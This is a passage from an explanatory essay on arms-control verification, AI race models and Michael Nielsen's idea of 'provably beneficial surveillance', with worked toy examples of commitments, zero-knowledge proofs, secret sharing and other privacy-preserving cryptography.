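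- **The great powers between the wars.** Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces did need them, partly because civilian aircraft were easy to convert for military use. Britain refused, fearing that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were and that France would stop trusting its promise of protection.
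- **The Cold War.** Talks on limiting missiles failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were mobile, so satellites were not enough. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. These included a sensor at a Soviet factory that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

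These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases for variety rather than at random. The documents they quote show officials worrying about this problem. Their claim that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off is harder to support. They argue that thorough inspections could have reassured Washington, because the Iraq Survey Group established that there were no weapons. But it did so after the invasion, in a country that American and allied troops controlled.

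According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty within a country, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible.

A neutral inspector who reported only whether a country was complying would avoid the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust that inspector. Iraq's experience shows why they might not. Cryptographic methods might reduce the need for trust, for example by confirming that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Countries could also make cheating easier to spot by banning the civilian version of a technology along with the military one. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all motor vehicles would have made armies between the world wars easier to monitor, but it would also have deprived civilians of vehicles.

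### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race riskier

Information can be dangerous even if nobody uses it to plan an attack. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI system and finds that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another.

Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance that its system causes a disaster for everyone. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams that regard losing the race as no better than a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

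| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 2 | Capability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak reduces its safety precautions to stay in the race, which puts pressure on stronger teams to do the same. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader risks losing if its safety level exceeds its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead but chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing 0.1. The rival would then have a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but it has nothing to lose. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

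The result depends on the model's details. In the right-hand column, once each team knows its own capability, learning the other team's does not change the average risk. The model also assumes that the team with the better score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. A state's chance of winning is

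e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *k*₁ is its own capability minus safety, *k*₂ is its rival's, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 2 and 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back on safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They expect races to be more decisive when the new technology refines an existing one, and less so when researchers must still search widely for something that works.

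Ignorance of a rival's progress can also be dangerous. The Manhattan Project hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because its scientists feared that Germany might build one first. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help develop the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

However, people who learn they are far behind may not give up as calmly as the states in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to riskier choices. The finding is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis, and the players risked only losses to themselves, not harm to others.

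*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers another kind of information, whether a rival has stopped. In its model, two firms would each like to stop if the other did. If a firm learns of the other's decision too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes. But when each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped then has less of a downside and neither firm wants to stop first. Still faster detection solves the problem, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

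These results are a reason to be careful about what monitors report. Members of a pact to limit AI training need to know whether a rival has kept to the limit, but not how good its models are.

### New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required each country to reveal how many nuclear warheads it had deployed, but not their design. From 2018 it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are those on long-range missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Every bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

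The two countries could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. They therefore exchanged data every six months, notified each other when weapons moved, and allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one to check. The hosts opened that missile with its warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like.

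Random checks were better at catching large violations than small ones. If a country had secretly added warheads to a fifth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If it had added them to only 2 per cent, the chance would have been 18 per cent. That was probably good enough, since a few extra warheads would make little difference to a country that already faced 1,550.

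Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2021, the Biden administration and Russia extended the treaty for five years, just before it expired. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating over weapons the treaty didn't cover, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States.

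Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes this as a suspension of the treaty's "transparency process", and Russia did say it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, which was a mild penalty for a country that had already decided to do without inspections.

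Without inspections, the United States could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. The State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, though it saw no sign of a large build-up.

The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026, and its limits are no longer legally binding. The previous September, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. This conditional commitment didn't include inspections, and the two governments had not turned it into a formal agreement by the time the treaty ended. Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos, but neither has the right to look inside the other's missiles.

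Better ways of counting warheads would not be enough to replace the treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two adversaries have to be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

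## What provably beneficial surveillance means

Provably beneficial surveillance would detect preparations for a catastrophe while revealing as little as possible about everything else people do. It would apply to a whole society the principle behind New START's inspections, which let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. Nobody has built such a system, and Nielsen doesn't claim to know how.

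### From a question to two conditions

Nielsen first sketched the idea in December 2023, in response to Bostrom's argument that states might one day have to watch everyone. He found parts of that argument Orwellian but didn't want to dismiss it reflexively, so he asked whether anyone could design a surveillance system that enhanced liberty. Such a system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the ability to pursue most science.

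In his account, most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely share the work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. Their designers have typically put the regime first, so many obvious ways of reducing abuse remain untried, which he found encouraging. He suggested the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge try to put users first.

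A year later, Nielsen set out two conditions. Surveillance, together with the policing that follows from it, should:

- be compatible with liberal values or strengthen them, by which he means improving the welfare of everyone "except those undermining the common good";
- be sufficient to prevent catastrophic threats to society.

The safety condition is very demanding if a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause one, and the system has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one group succeeds is still about 10 per cent each year and 63 per cent over a decade. To bring the ten-year chance below 1 per cent, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 10,000.

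The liberty condition is incomplete because somebody has to decide who is undermining the common good, and many governments would include journalists or strikers. It would be safer to limit the system to detecting acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, which are the acts that most concern Bostrom.

Nielsen hopes to meet both conditions by extending an old tradition of limits on power, which includes search warrants, due process, habeas corpus (the right to have a court decide whether a detention is lawful) and the separation of powers. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others. Nielsen would build a similar arrangement into the systems that carry information, partly through cryptography. Institutions would monitor and audit one another, and some would have a reason to expose the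 others' abuses.

For example, suppose a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses has a camera over its freezer. The laboratory could keep the encrypted recordings, while a health agency ran the software that raises alarms. Nobody could view a recording unless a judge and the agency both supplied their parts of the key, so the agency could abuse the camera only with the judge's help. A civil liberties group could earn a reward for each improper viewing it uncovered.

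In his 2026 talk, Nielsen asked whether surveillance could protect people in this way without relying on a trusted authority, and answered, "Not with current understanding." He still wants people to work on the problem, because societies are already sliding into surveillance in response to crises, often with systems designed by the police or other powerful bodies.

In 2024 he called the idea one of "last resort" and said writing about it was unpleasant. He believes safety will probably require more surveillance in the long run, but fears that under existing forms of government, surveillance could be as harmful as the dangers it is meant to prevent.

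### The debt to provably beneficial AI

The name echoes "provably beneficial AI", the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build AI systems that aim only to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are. In a simple model, he and his colleagues proved that such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's wish to do so is evidence that the machine is about to do harm. The proof assumes, among other things, that the person is a reasonably good judge of their own interests.

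Nielsen doubts that such a guarantee would last. Even if consumer companies built provably beneficial systems, he expects armies, criminals and terrorists to modify them. He hoped surveillance would be better suited to a guarantee, because it is more naturally a monopoly than computing and more naturally suited to preventing harm.

However, his objection to Russell's proposal applies to surveillance too. The operator of a monitoring system can modify it, so a guarantee about the original design gives little assurance of what the system will do after a change of government. A monopoly makes this more dangerous, because citizens can't switch to another provider. Nielsen's later emphasis on institutions that audit one another eases the problem but doesn't remove it. To meet the safety condition, the system as a whole must still be able to detect every determined group, wherever it is.

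### How other proposals would use the camera

Several other writers have proposed ways to make surveillance safer or less one-sided, and the laboratory camera helps to show how they differ.

Under Bostrom's preventive policing, the state would receive the footage and could intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to anything suspicious in the recordings. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In it, he claims that a general ability to protect civilisation from such dangers would require very effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, but he leaves open whether this ability would be worth the drawbacks. He also discusses safeguards, such as requiring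 several independent parties to approve the system's use. But a system that prevented every catastrophe and destroyed liberty would still count as effective preventive policing, though it would fail Nielsen's definition.

The science fiction writer David Brin took a different approach in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread no matter what anyone did, and argued that the public should be able to watch the authorities as easily as the authorities watch the public. Anyone could then view the freezer and the office where officials view it. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't produce equal power. For example, a citizen who learns a police officer's name still has much less power than the officer, who can arrest them.

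The blog Amor Mundi (2005), which is hostile to Brin, argues that he treats facts as if their meaning were obvious to anyone who sees them, like the emperor's nakedness in the fairy tale. This is a fair worry about the camera, because viewers could watch a researcher take a vial from the freezer at midnight and disagree about whether she was stealing it or working late.

Sousveillance, a term associated with the engineer Steve Mann, means watching from below. Individuals carry their own devices and record the institutions that usually watch them. In the laboratory, junior staff might record their managers and the inspectors. Nielsen sees sousveillance as a generalisation of what the urban theorist Jane Jacobs called "eyes on the street", the safety that comes from having many different people around who notice trouble and step in. Sousveillance spreads power more widely than a central system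 does, but it works only where someone else is present, so it would miss a researcher working alone with a private freezer.

In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued for surveillance that protects privacy and is accountable to the public. He described two trade-offs. Opening a bag to check for a bomb also reveals everything else in it. Publishing the rule police use to decide whose bags to open lets people check that it is fair, but also helps bombers avoid being searched.

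Garfinkel uses a bomb-sniffing dog to show how both trade-offs could be eased. An officer opens a bag only if the dog barks, so with a perfect dog the officer learns nothing about innocent people's bags except that they contain no bomb. The bag's owner can also see that the officer is using a dog and hear whether it barks. Software monitoring the freezer could similarly alert a person only when somebody opened the door without authorisation. It could also keep a log for auditors, and its error rate would be easier to measure than a guard's. Garfinkel's aim is more modest than Nielsen's, because he wants to reduce the trade-offs and doesn't require the result to prevent every catastrophe.

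"Structured transparency" is a more general framework that Garfinkel helped to develop with Andrew Trask and other co-authors in 2020. It asks who should be able to learn what, and for which purpose, and then how to prevent every other use of the information. For the camera, the designers would have to specify:

- how to stop whoever processes the footage from seeing or copying it;
- how to stop others from working out private details from the alerts;
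- how the agency can tell that the footage is genuine;
- how it can tell that the software processed the footage correctly;
- who can change any of these rules.

The framework applies equally well to medical research and advertising. It helps people build the information flows they want, but they still have to decide which flows are good.

### What a proof can cover

Nielsen uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't think anyone could prove mathematically that a surveillance system is beneficial, because mathematics can't settle what will happen in the real world. He considered other names and chose "provably beneficial surveillance" as the best compromise, but it is easy to misread.

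Suppose *x* is everything the camera records and *f* is the rule that turns the recording into an alert. A typical privacy proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the watcher learns *f*(*x*) and nothing else about *x*. The assumptions might be that nobody can break the encryption, that the two holders of the key don't conspire, and that the computer is running the program its operator says it is.

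The proof does not establish whether *f* is a good rule. If *f* outputs the whole recording, the watcher learns everything and the proof still holds. Even a rule that reveals little in each answer can become intrusive when the watcher can ask many questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person from a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The designers therefore have to limit what each answer reveals, which questions the watcher can ask, and how often.

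Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could often use them to prove that it was still following a rule the public had approved, without publishing the details. It could also prove that the rule met a formal definition of fairness, though people would still have to choose that definition.

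A smoke alarm, a search warrant and an imaginary detector of political dissent show how far a proof is from a guarantee of benefit.

A smoke alarm monitors a home day and night, and almost nobody minds. It has no camera or microphone and sends nothing to the authorities, so it can reveal only that there may be smoke. Its owner can open it and check. The alarm's physical components limit what it can reveal, which is close to Nielsen's ideal of limits that technology or the laws of nature enforce. People could establish that smoke alarms are beneficial without a theorem, because they could see how the alarms worked and what they did. An alarm with a microphone and an internet connection might detect fires just as well, but its owner would have to trust whoever controlled the software.

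A search warrant has almost the opposite strengths. To get one, the police must persuade a judge that they have good reason to search a particular place for particular things. The judge can therefore consider whether the search is justified, which no proof can establish. But nothing physically stops an officer from searching without a warrant, so the protection depends on courts that punish improper searches. Encryption could strengthen the warrant by making the evidence unreadable until the judge released a key. It would then be possible to prove that nobody could read the evidence without the key, but not that the judge was right to release it.

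The dissent detector is software that a government installs on every phone. It reads all messages, identifies supporters of a banned opposition party without error, and sends their names to the police. A proof shows that the police learn nothing about anyone else. Most people have far more privacy under this system than East Germans had under the Stasi, their secret police. But it is also a nearly perfect tool of oppression, and its privacy protections make it worse. Most citizens lose nothing they can notice, so they have less reason to object, and the police don't waste time on people who don't support the party.

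The detector and the bomb-sniffing dog work the same way and differ only in what they look for. The detector clearly violates liberal values, but the government that runs it would say its opponents were undermining the common good. A cryptographer could certify the detector without taking a side in that argument.

### The argument that surveillance leads to tyranny

Rulers have long understood the link between surveillance and power. Nielsen quotes the Chinese philosopher Han Fei, who in the third century BCE advised rulers who wanted to keep their thrones to combine surveillance with heavy punishments. When Nielsen describes his own idea, many people reply that sufficiently pervasive surveillance inevitably leads to totalitarianism. Their argument might go as follows:

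1. Preventing catastrophe requires monitoring nearly everything that people do.
2. Whoever monitors people gains power over them.
3. That power ends up in the hands of a few.
4. No safeguard will restrain those few for ever.
5. Once they abuse their power, they can use surveillance to defeat anyone who tries to remove them.

Whether nearly everything needs to be monitored depends on the danger. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, so inspectors can concentrate on a few kinds of facility and don't need to monitor private homes. If people could make an equally destructive weapon from glass, metal and batteries, there would be no such bottleneck, and the need to monitor nearly everything would be much more plausible. Provably beneficial surveillance is therefore easiest to imagine for the dangers that require the least monitoring.

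Nielsen accepts that monitoring gives the watcher power. How much power depends on what the watcher learns. An official who learns only that a freezer is open has much less power over the laboratory's staff than one who can read their messages.

Whether power ends up with a few people depends on who holds the data and the keys. A separation of powers can in principle prevent any one body from using the system alone, but a leader who controls the courts, the agency and the police also controls all the keys. Cryptography can't detect whether a decision to use them was forced.

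The argument depends on the claim that no safeguard lasts for ever. A safeguard with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within 50 years. The surveillance has to stay in place indefinitely because the danger it guards against may never go away. Constitutions face the same problem, and some have survived for centuries, but their citizens could organise against a would-be tyrant without a monitoring system recording their first meeting. Such monitoring would also make abuse very hard to reverse.

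Nielsen's main counterevidence is that technology companies have done less harm than he expected. In 2023 he observed that Apple knew far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet serious abuses seemed rare. He considered why in an interview, *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (Sina, 2025). He didn't fully accept the usual answer that customers can switch to a competitor, because anyone who gives up Google's services becomes less effective at work. He speculated that employees refuse to build truly horrible systems, and that selling advertisements is a relatively benign way to profit from knowing so much about people.

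These explanations are only somewhat reassuring. Apple can't imprison anyone, as Nielsen acknowledges, but provably beneficial surveillance includes policing. A government that wants to stay in power also has different incentives from a company that wants to sell advertisements. By 2024, Nielsen had become less charitable about these companies, writing that their surveillance was still aimed at control and domination.

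His more direct reply to the argument from tyranny is that it "tautologically" doesn't apply. Provably beneficial surveillance is compatible with liberal values by definition, so a system that led to tyranny wouldn't be an example of it.

This is true but proves very little. Someone could define a harmless cigarette as one that never causes disease. Evidence about lung cancer would then not apply to it, but the definition wouldn't bring such a cigarette into existence. Nielsen's reply correctly answers a critic who says that provably beneficial surveillance would be tyrannical. But a more careful critic would say that no pervasive system could ever meet the definition, and the reply begs the question against this critic because it assumes that one could.

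Nielsen largely avoids this mistake because he presents the existence of such a system as an open question. The tautology helps keep that question open, but it gives no reason to expect the answer to be yes. The critics would also do better to claim that pervasive surveillance usually ends in tyranny, rather than "inevitably". One lasting counterexample would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one, which would be reason enough to reject most proposals.

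The name is also dangerous, because any government could attach it to an ordinary surveillance programme. Nielsen recognises that the "over my dead body" reaction helps keep surveillance from going too far, and that his concept inherently undermines that reaction, though he considers this a very small step.

### Privacy as a social good

Surveillance can do harm even if nobody abuses it. People who might be watched may avoid unusual books, friends or opinions. They can't easily verify a promise that the software detects only weapons, and even a proof that convinces cryptographers may not reassure them.

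Nielsen thinks a designer of provably beneficial surveillance needs to understand what privacy is for. In his view, privacy gives people some control over their lives and makes them feel safe enough to experiment with thoughts and feelings, which helps them grow. Society then benefits from a greater variety of ideas and ways of living. Privacy also supports other rights, such as freedom of speech and association. He points to people under Stalin and the Stasi who gave up such experiments because they feared that a friend or even their own child would betray them. He thinks this damaged their whole culture as well as the people themselves.

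He even says that without privacy there would have been no Copernicus, Galileo, Jane Austen, Rachel Carson or Martin Luther King. Copernicus and Austen support this claim better than King does. Copernicus showed an outline of his theory to a few people decades before he published it in full, and Austen's novels appeared without her name during her lifetime. But King achieved what he did while the FBI was bugging his hotel rooms. His case shows that surveillance can be cruel and unjust, but not that it always prevents change.

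One person's privacy can also benefit others, so letting each person decide whether to trade it for safety or convenience can create the same problem as the five firms' precautions. Suppose a company offers each of 1,000 people a service worth 5 to them in return for their location data. Each person who accepts loses privacy worth 1 to them. Their data also makes it easier to identify anyone who behaves unusually, which does 10 worth of harm to the whole group, or 0.01 per person. Each person gains almost 4 by accepting, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 accept, the combined harm to the group is 10 per person, which leaves everyone 6 worse off even though they all consented.

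The political scientist Priscilla Regan made a related argument in *Legislating Privacy* (1995). She thought that American supporters of privacy had weakened their case by treating privacy only as an individual right, which made it look like a private interest competing with social goods such as law enforcement. If privacy is also a social good, then protecting it and limiting it each have both benefits and harms for society.

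Nielsen sees privacy partly as a question of how a society distributes power, and suggests that people need privacy most where they have least power. He doesn't conclude that privacy should be absolute, but his view differs from Brin's symmetrical openness. This view implies that an official who views the laboratory's recordings should leave a public record of doing so, while the junior researcher in them should stay anonymous unless there is good reason to identify her.

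### Defence before monitoring

Another way to avoid the dangers of surveillance is to rely on it less. Vitalik Buterin, who helped devise quadratic funding, published a manifesto in 2023 for what he calls d/acc. The "d" stands for "defensive", among other things, and "acc" for "acceleration". He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make attacks less effective, especially those that don't give a central authority more power. Examples include air filters, vaccines and more secure software.

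Defence has a clear advantage over monitoring. A good air filter removes a dangerous virus whether it came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. Nobody has to identify the attacker in advance, and the filter's owner gains no power over anyone else. If the filter fails, people are as vulnerable as they were before, but they haven't built a surveillance system that a tyrant could later take over.

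Societies already deal with fire largely in this way. Nielsen mentions a half-serious observation, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, that a high-containment biology laboratory costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Ordinary buildings would not need that much containment, and the comparison suggests that rich countries could afford to make them much safer if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

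Somebody still has to pay for the defences, and a building's owner has too little reason to buy a filter that mainly protects other people. Nielsen supports efforts, including Buterin's, to develop financial tools for such problems, but says that both Buterin and Bostrom leave open how to make markets favour protective technology. A defence-first strategy would therefore depend heavily on collective-action tools.

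Some dangers may also be extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technology exists. Nielsen calls these dominant recipes for ruin. His deliberately far-fetched example is a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it, which would require knowing who was doing that research. Less exotic dangers could be as hard to defend against for a time if an attack spread faster than people could build the defence.

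Defence and monitoring are also hard to separate. Hannu Rajaniemi, a biotechnology executive, has imagined an "immune-computer interface", a device that would detect pathogens around its wearer and adjust the wearer's immune system to fight them. The device is defensive and could be highly decentralised, but it relies on constant monitoring, and Nielsen warns that an attacker might use it to harm or control the wearer.

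Asking what a system observes may be more useful than asking whether it counts as defence. A laboratory that tests a city's sewage for a new virus can detect its arrival without learning who is infected, but the same test on a single house's drain would come close to identifying the patient.

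## Cryptographic methods that limit what a monitor learns

Testing a whole city's sewage protects privacy because the pipes mix everyone's waste before anyone takes a sample. Most data aren't mixed this way. Camera footage and sales records point to particular people, and a monitor has traditionally had to collect all of this data to find the small part that matters. Cryptography lets a monitor check one fact about a set of data while the rest stays hidden.

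The laboratory with a camera over its virus freezer can illustrate most of these methods. The health agency wants to know that nobody is stealing viruses, while the laboratory wants to protect its staff's privacy and its unpublished research.

### Commitments

A commitment lets someone fix a piece of information now and reveal it later, like a sealed envelope. It must be hiding, meaning nobody can tell from the commitment what the information is, and binding, meaning the person who made it cannot later claim the information was different.

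Suppose the laboratory has 12 vials in its freezer. It picks a long random number, puts that number and the 12 through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, and publishes the string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string or to find two inputs that give the same string. If inspectors later ask for the count, the laboratory reveals the 12 and the random number, and they check that these produce the published string. If the laboratory had hashed the count alone, inspectors could have worked it out by hashing every number from 0 to 1,000 and seeing which one matched.

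The commitment stops the laboratory from rewriting its records after a theft, but it doesn't show that there were ever 12 vials.

Each country could likewise make a cryptographic commitment to a list of its warheads' locations, then open only the entries for the sites that inspectors choose to visit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) is a recent example of research on protecting the data that countries exchange.

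### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that a statement is true. An honest prover must also be able to convince the checker, and someone trying to prove a false statement must have almost no chance of succeeding.

A group at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives a simple example. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, describe someone who claims to know the two prime factors of a large number but doesn't want to reveal them. The proof uses only the remainders left after dividing by that number. Anyone who knows the factors can easily find square roots in this arithmetic, and for anyone else it is practically impossible if the number is large. With the number 77, whose factors are 7 and 11, one round between a company and an inspector might go as follows:

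1. The inspector picks 10, squares it and sends the company the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23.
2. The company picks 5 at random and sends back two remainders. One is 25, from 5², and the other is 36, from 23 × 25 = 575.
3. The inspector chooses one of the two and asks for its square root.
4. The company answers 5 if he chose 25 and 50 if he chose 36. He checks the answer by squaring it. For example, 50² is 2,500, which leaves a remainder of 36.

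The company got 50 by multiplying its 5 by a square root of 23. A fraud who couldn't find that root could prepare an answer to either question but not to both, so each round has an even chance of exposing the fraud. After 20 rounds, the fraud's chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million.

The random 5 keeps the factors secret. In this arithmetic 23 has several square roots, including 45. If the company sent 45, the inspector could subtract his 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

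Newer proofs can cover far more complicated statements and fit into a single short message that anyone can check later. For instance, the laboratory could prove that the freezer log it committed to contains no openings after midnight, without revealing the log to anyone.

### Splitting a key among several holders

Threshold secret sharing splits a key among several holders so that only a set number of them together can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key to the laboratory's recordings is the number 7, and any two of a court, an ombudsman and a company should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks a random slope, here 3, and takes the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The court receives the value of *y* at *x* = 1, which is 10. The ombudsman receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 13, and the company receives the value at *x* = 3,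 which is 16.

Any two points determine a line. Together, the court and the company can work out that the height rises by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3, and one step back from 10 gives the key, 7. The court alone can't do this, because its 10 fits a key of 7 with a slope of 3 just as well as a key of 2 with a slope of 8. Real systems use remainders after dividing by a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone who has only one share. To require three holders instead of two, designers replace the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

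The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key. If they add the line 5*x*, the shares become 15, 23 and 31, and the line still starts at 7. A thief who stole the court's old 10 and later steals the ombudsman's new 23 would calculate a key of −3 instead of 7. In many systems, the holders can also decrypt a single recording without putting the key together, so none of them can keep a copy of the key.

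### Computing on data that nobody can read

Splitting the key controls who can see a recording, but it doesn't help the agency search recordings that nobody should see. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it and produce an encrypted answer.

A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Someone who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The key holder decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder, which gives 8, the product of the original 2 and 4. This version would be easy to break and can only multiply. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009, allows both addition and multiplication, which together are enough for any computation.

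The agency could use homomorphic encryption to run alarm software on encrypted footage, but somebody has to decrypt the alarm. If the laboratory had the key, it could hide an alarm about itself, and if the agency had it, the agency could decrypt the footage too. The designers would therefore also need to split the key. Computing on encrypted data has also typically been thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious problem for continuous video but hardly matters for a few numbers a month.

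Secure multi-party computation lets several parties jointly calculate an answer from their private data without relying on one computer. Each party learns only the answer and whatever it can infer from the answer and its own data. Suppose three laboratories had 4, 7 and 2 accidents and want to publish the total without revealing their individual numbers. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it once any hundreds are dropped, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

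| | Part for first | Part for second | Part for third | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 61 | 88 | 55 | 4 |
| Second laboratory | 20 | 45 | 42 | 7 |
| Third laboratory | 93 | 31 | 78 | 2 |
| Total each one announces | 74 | 64 | 75 | 13 |

Each laboratory adds up the parts it has and announces the total. The three totals add up to 213, and dropping the hundreds leaves 13, the true number of accidents. The first laboratory learns that the other two had 9 accidents between them, but not how many each had. If two laboratories conspired, they could work out the third's number by subtracting their own from 13.

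The same kind of method can compare records. Garfinkel described a 2015 protocol that detects tax fraud by checking whether one company's reported purchases match another's reported sales. The tax office sees the discrepancies but not the companies' books. He believed the Estonian government had used it.

### Matching against a secret list

Suppose the police know that one person robbed three banks, and want to find out whose phone made calls near all three. They would usually collect the records of every phone near each bank, which may cover tens of thousands of people. Garfinkel pointed to a 2014 method that uses private set intersection to give the police only the names that appear in all three sets of records, perhaps one or two people.

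Sometimes the list itself is dangerous. A chemical supplier may want to check orders against a list of ingredients for a new nerve agent, but publishing the list would help poisoners. The supplier also doesn't want to show the list's owner what its customers buy. They can use an oblivious pseudorandom function, in which the supplier's computer is the client and the list owner's is the server. A hash function H first turns the ordered item *x* into a number H(*x*). In a small example, H(*x*) is 4, and both sides use remainders after dividing by 23:

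1. The client picks a secret number *r*, here 3, and blinds the item by raising 4 to the power 3. It sends the remainder, 18.
2. The server raises 18 to the power of its secret key *k*, here 5, and returns the remainder, 3.
3. The client removes its blinding by raising 3 to the power 4, and gets 12. (The power 4 undoes the power 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, and powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps.)

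The result equals the original 4 raised to the power 5. In symbols, the client sends H(*x*)^*r*, receives H(*x*)^(*rk*), and ends up with H(*x*)^*k*. The server never learns *x*, because every possible item could have produced the same 18 with a different *r*. With realistically large numbers, the client can't work out *k* either.

The list's owner has already applied *k* to every item on the list and given the supplier the results. If 12 is among them, the order matches an item on the list. Because each check must go through the server, the owner can limit how many guesses anyone makes about the list's contents. SecureDNA, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, uses a method of this kind.

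But the supplier is the one who learns of the match. This works for an honest supplier who wants to avoid selling to a poisoner, but a supplier who was part of the plot could ignore the result or check a different item.

### Auditing secret surveillance orders

American police who want someone's emails from a technology company often need a judge's order. The judge usually seals it so the suspect doesn't find out, and may also forbid the company from telling anyone. Google received 27,850 such requests in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal old orders, that hardly anyone can appeal, and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is. Abuse can also go unnoticed. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop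 on a love interest.

Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order. A group of computer scientists then showed how cryptography could go further, as Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, explain. Judges, police and companies would all post to a public ledger whose entries nobody could change:

1. The judge posts a commitment to each order and the date on which its secrecy expires.
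2. The police post a commitment to the request they send the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches a judge's order, for example because it names the same email address.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the data match the order.

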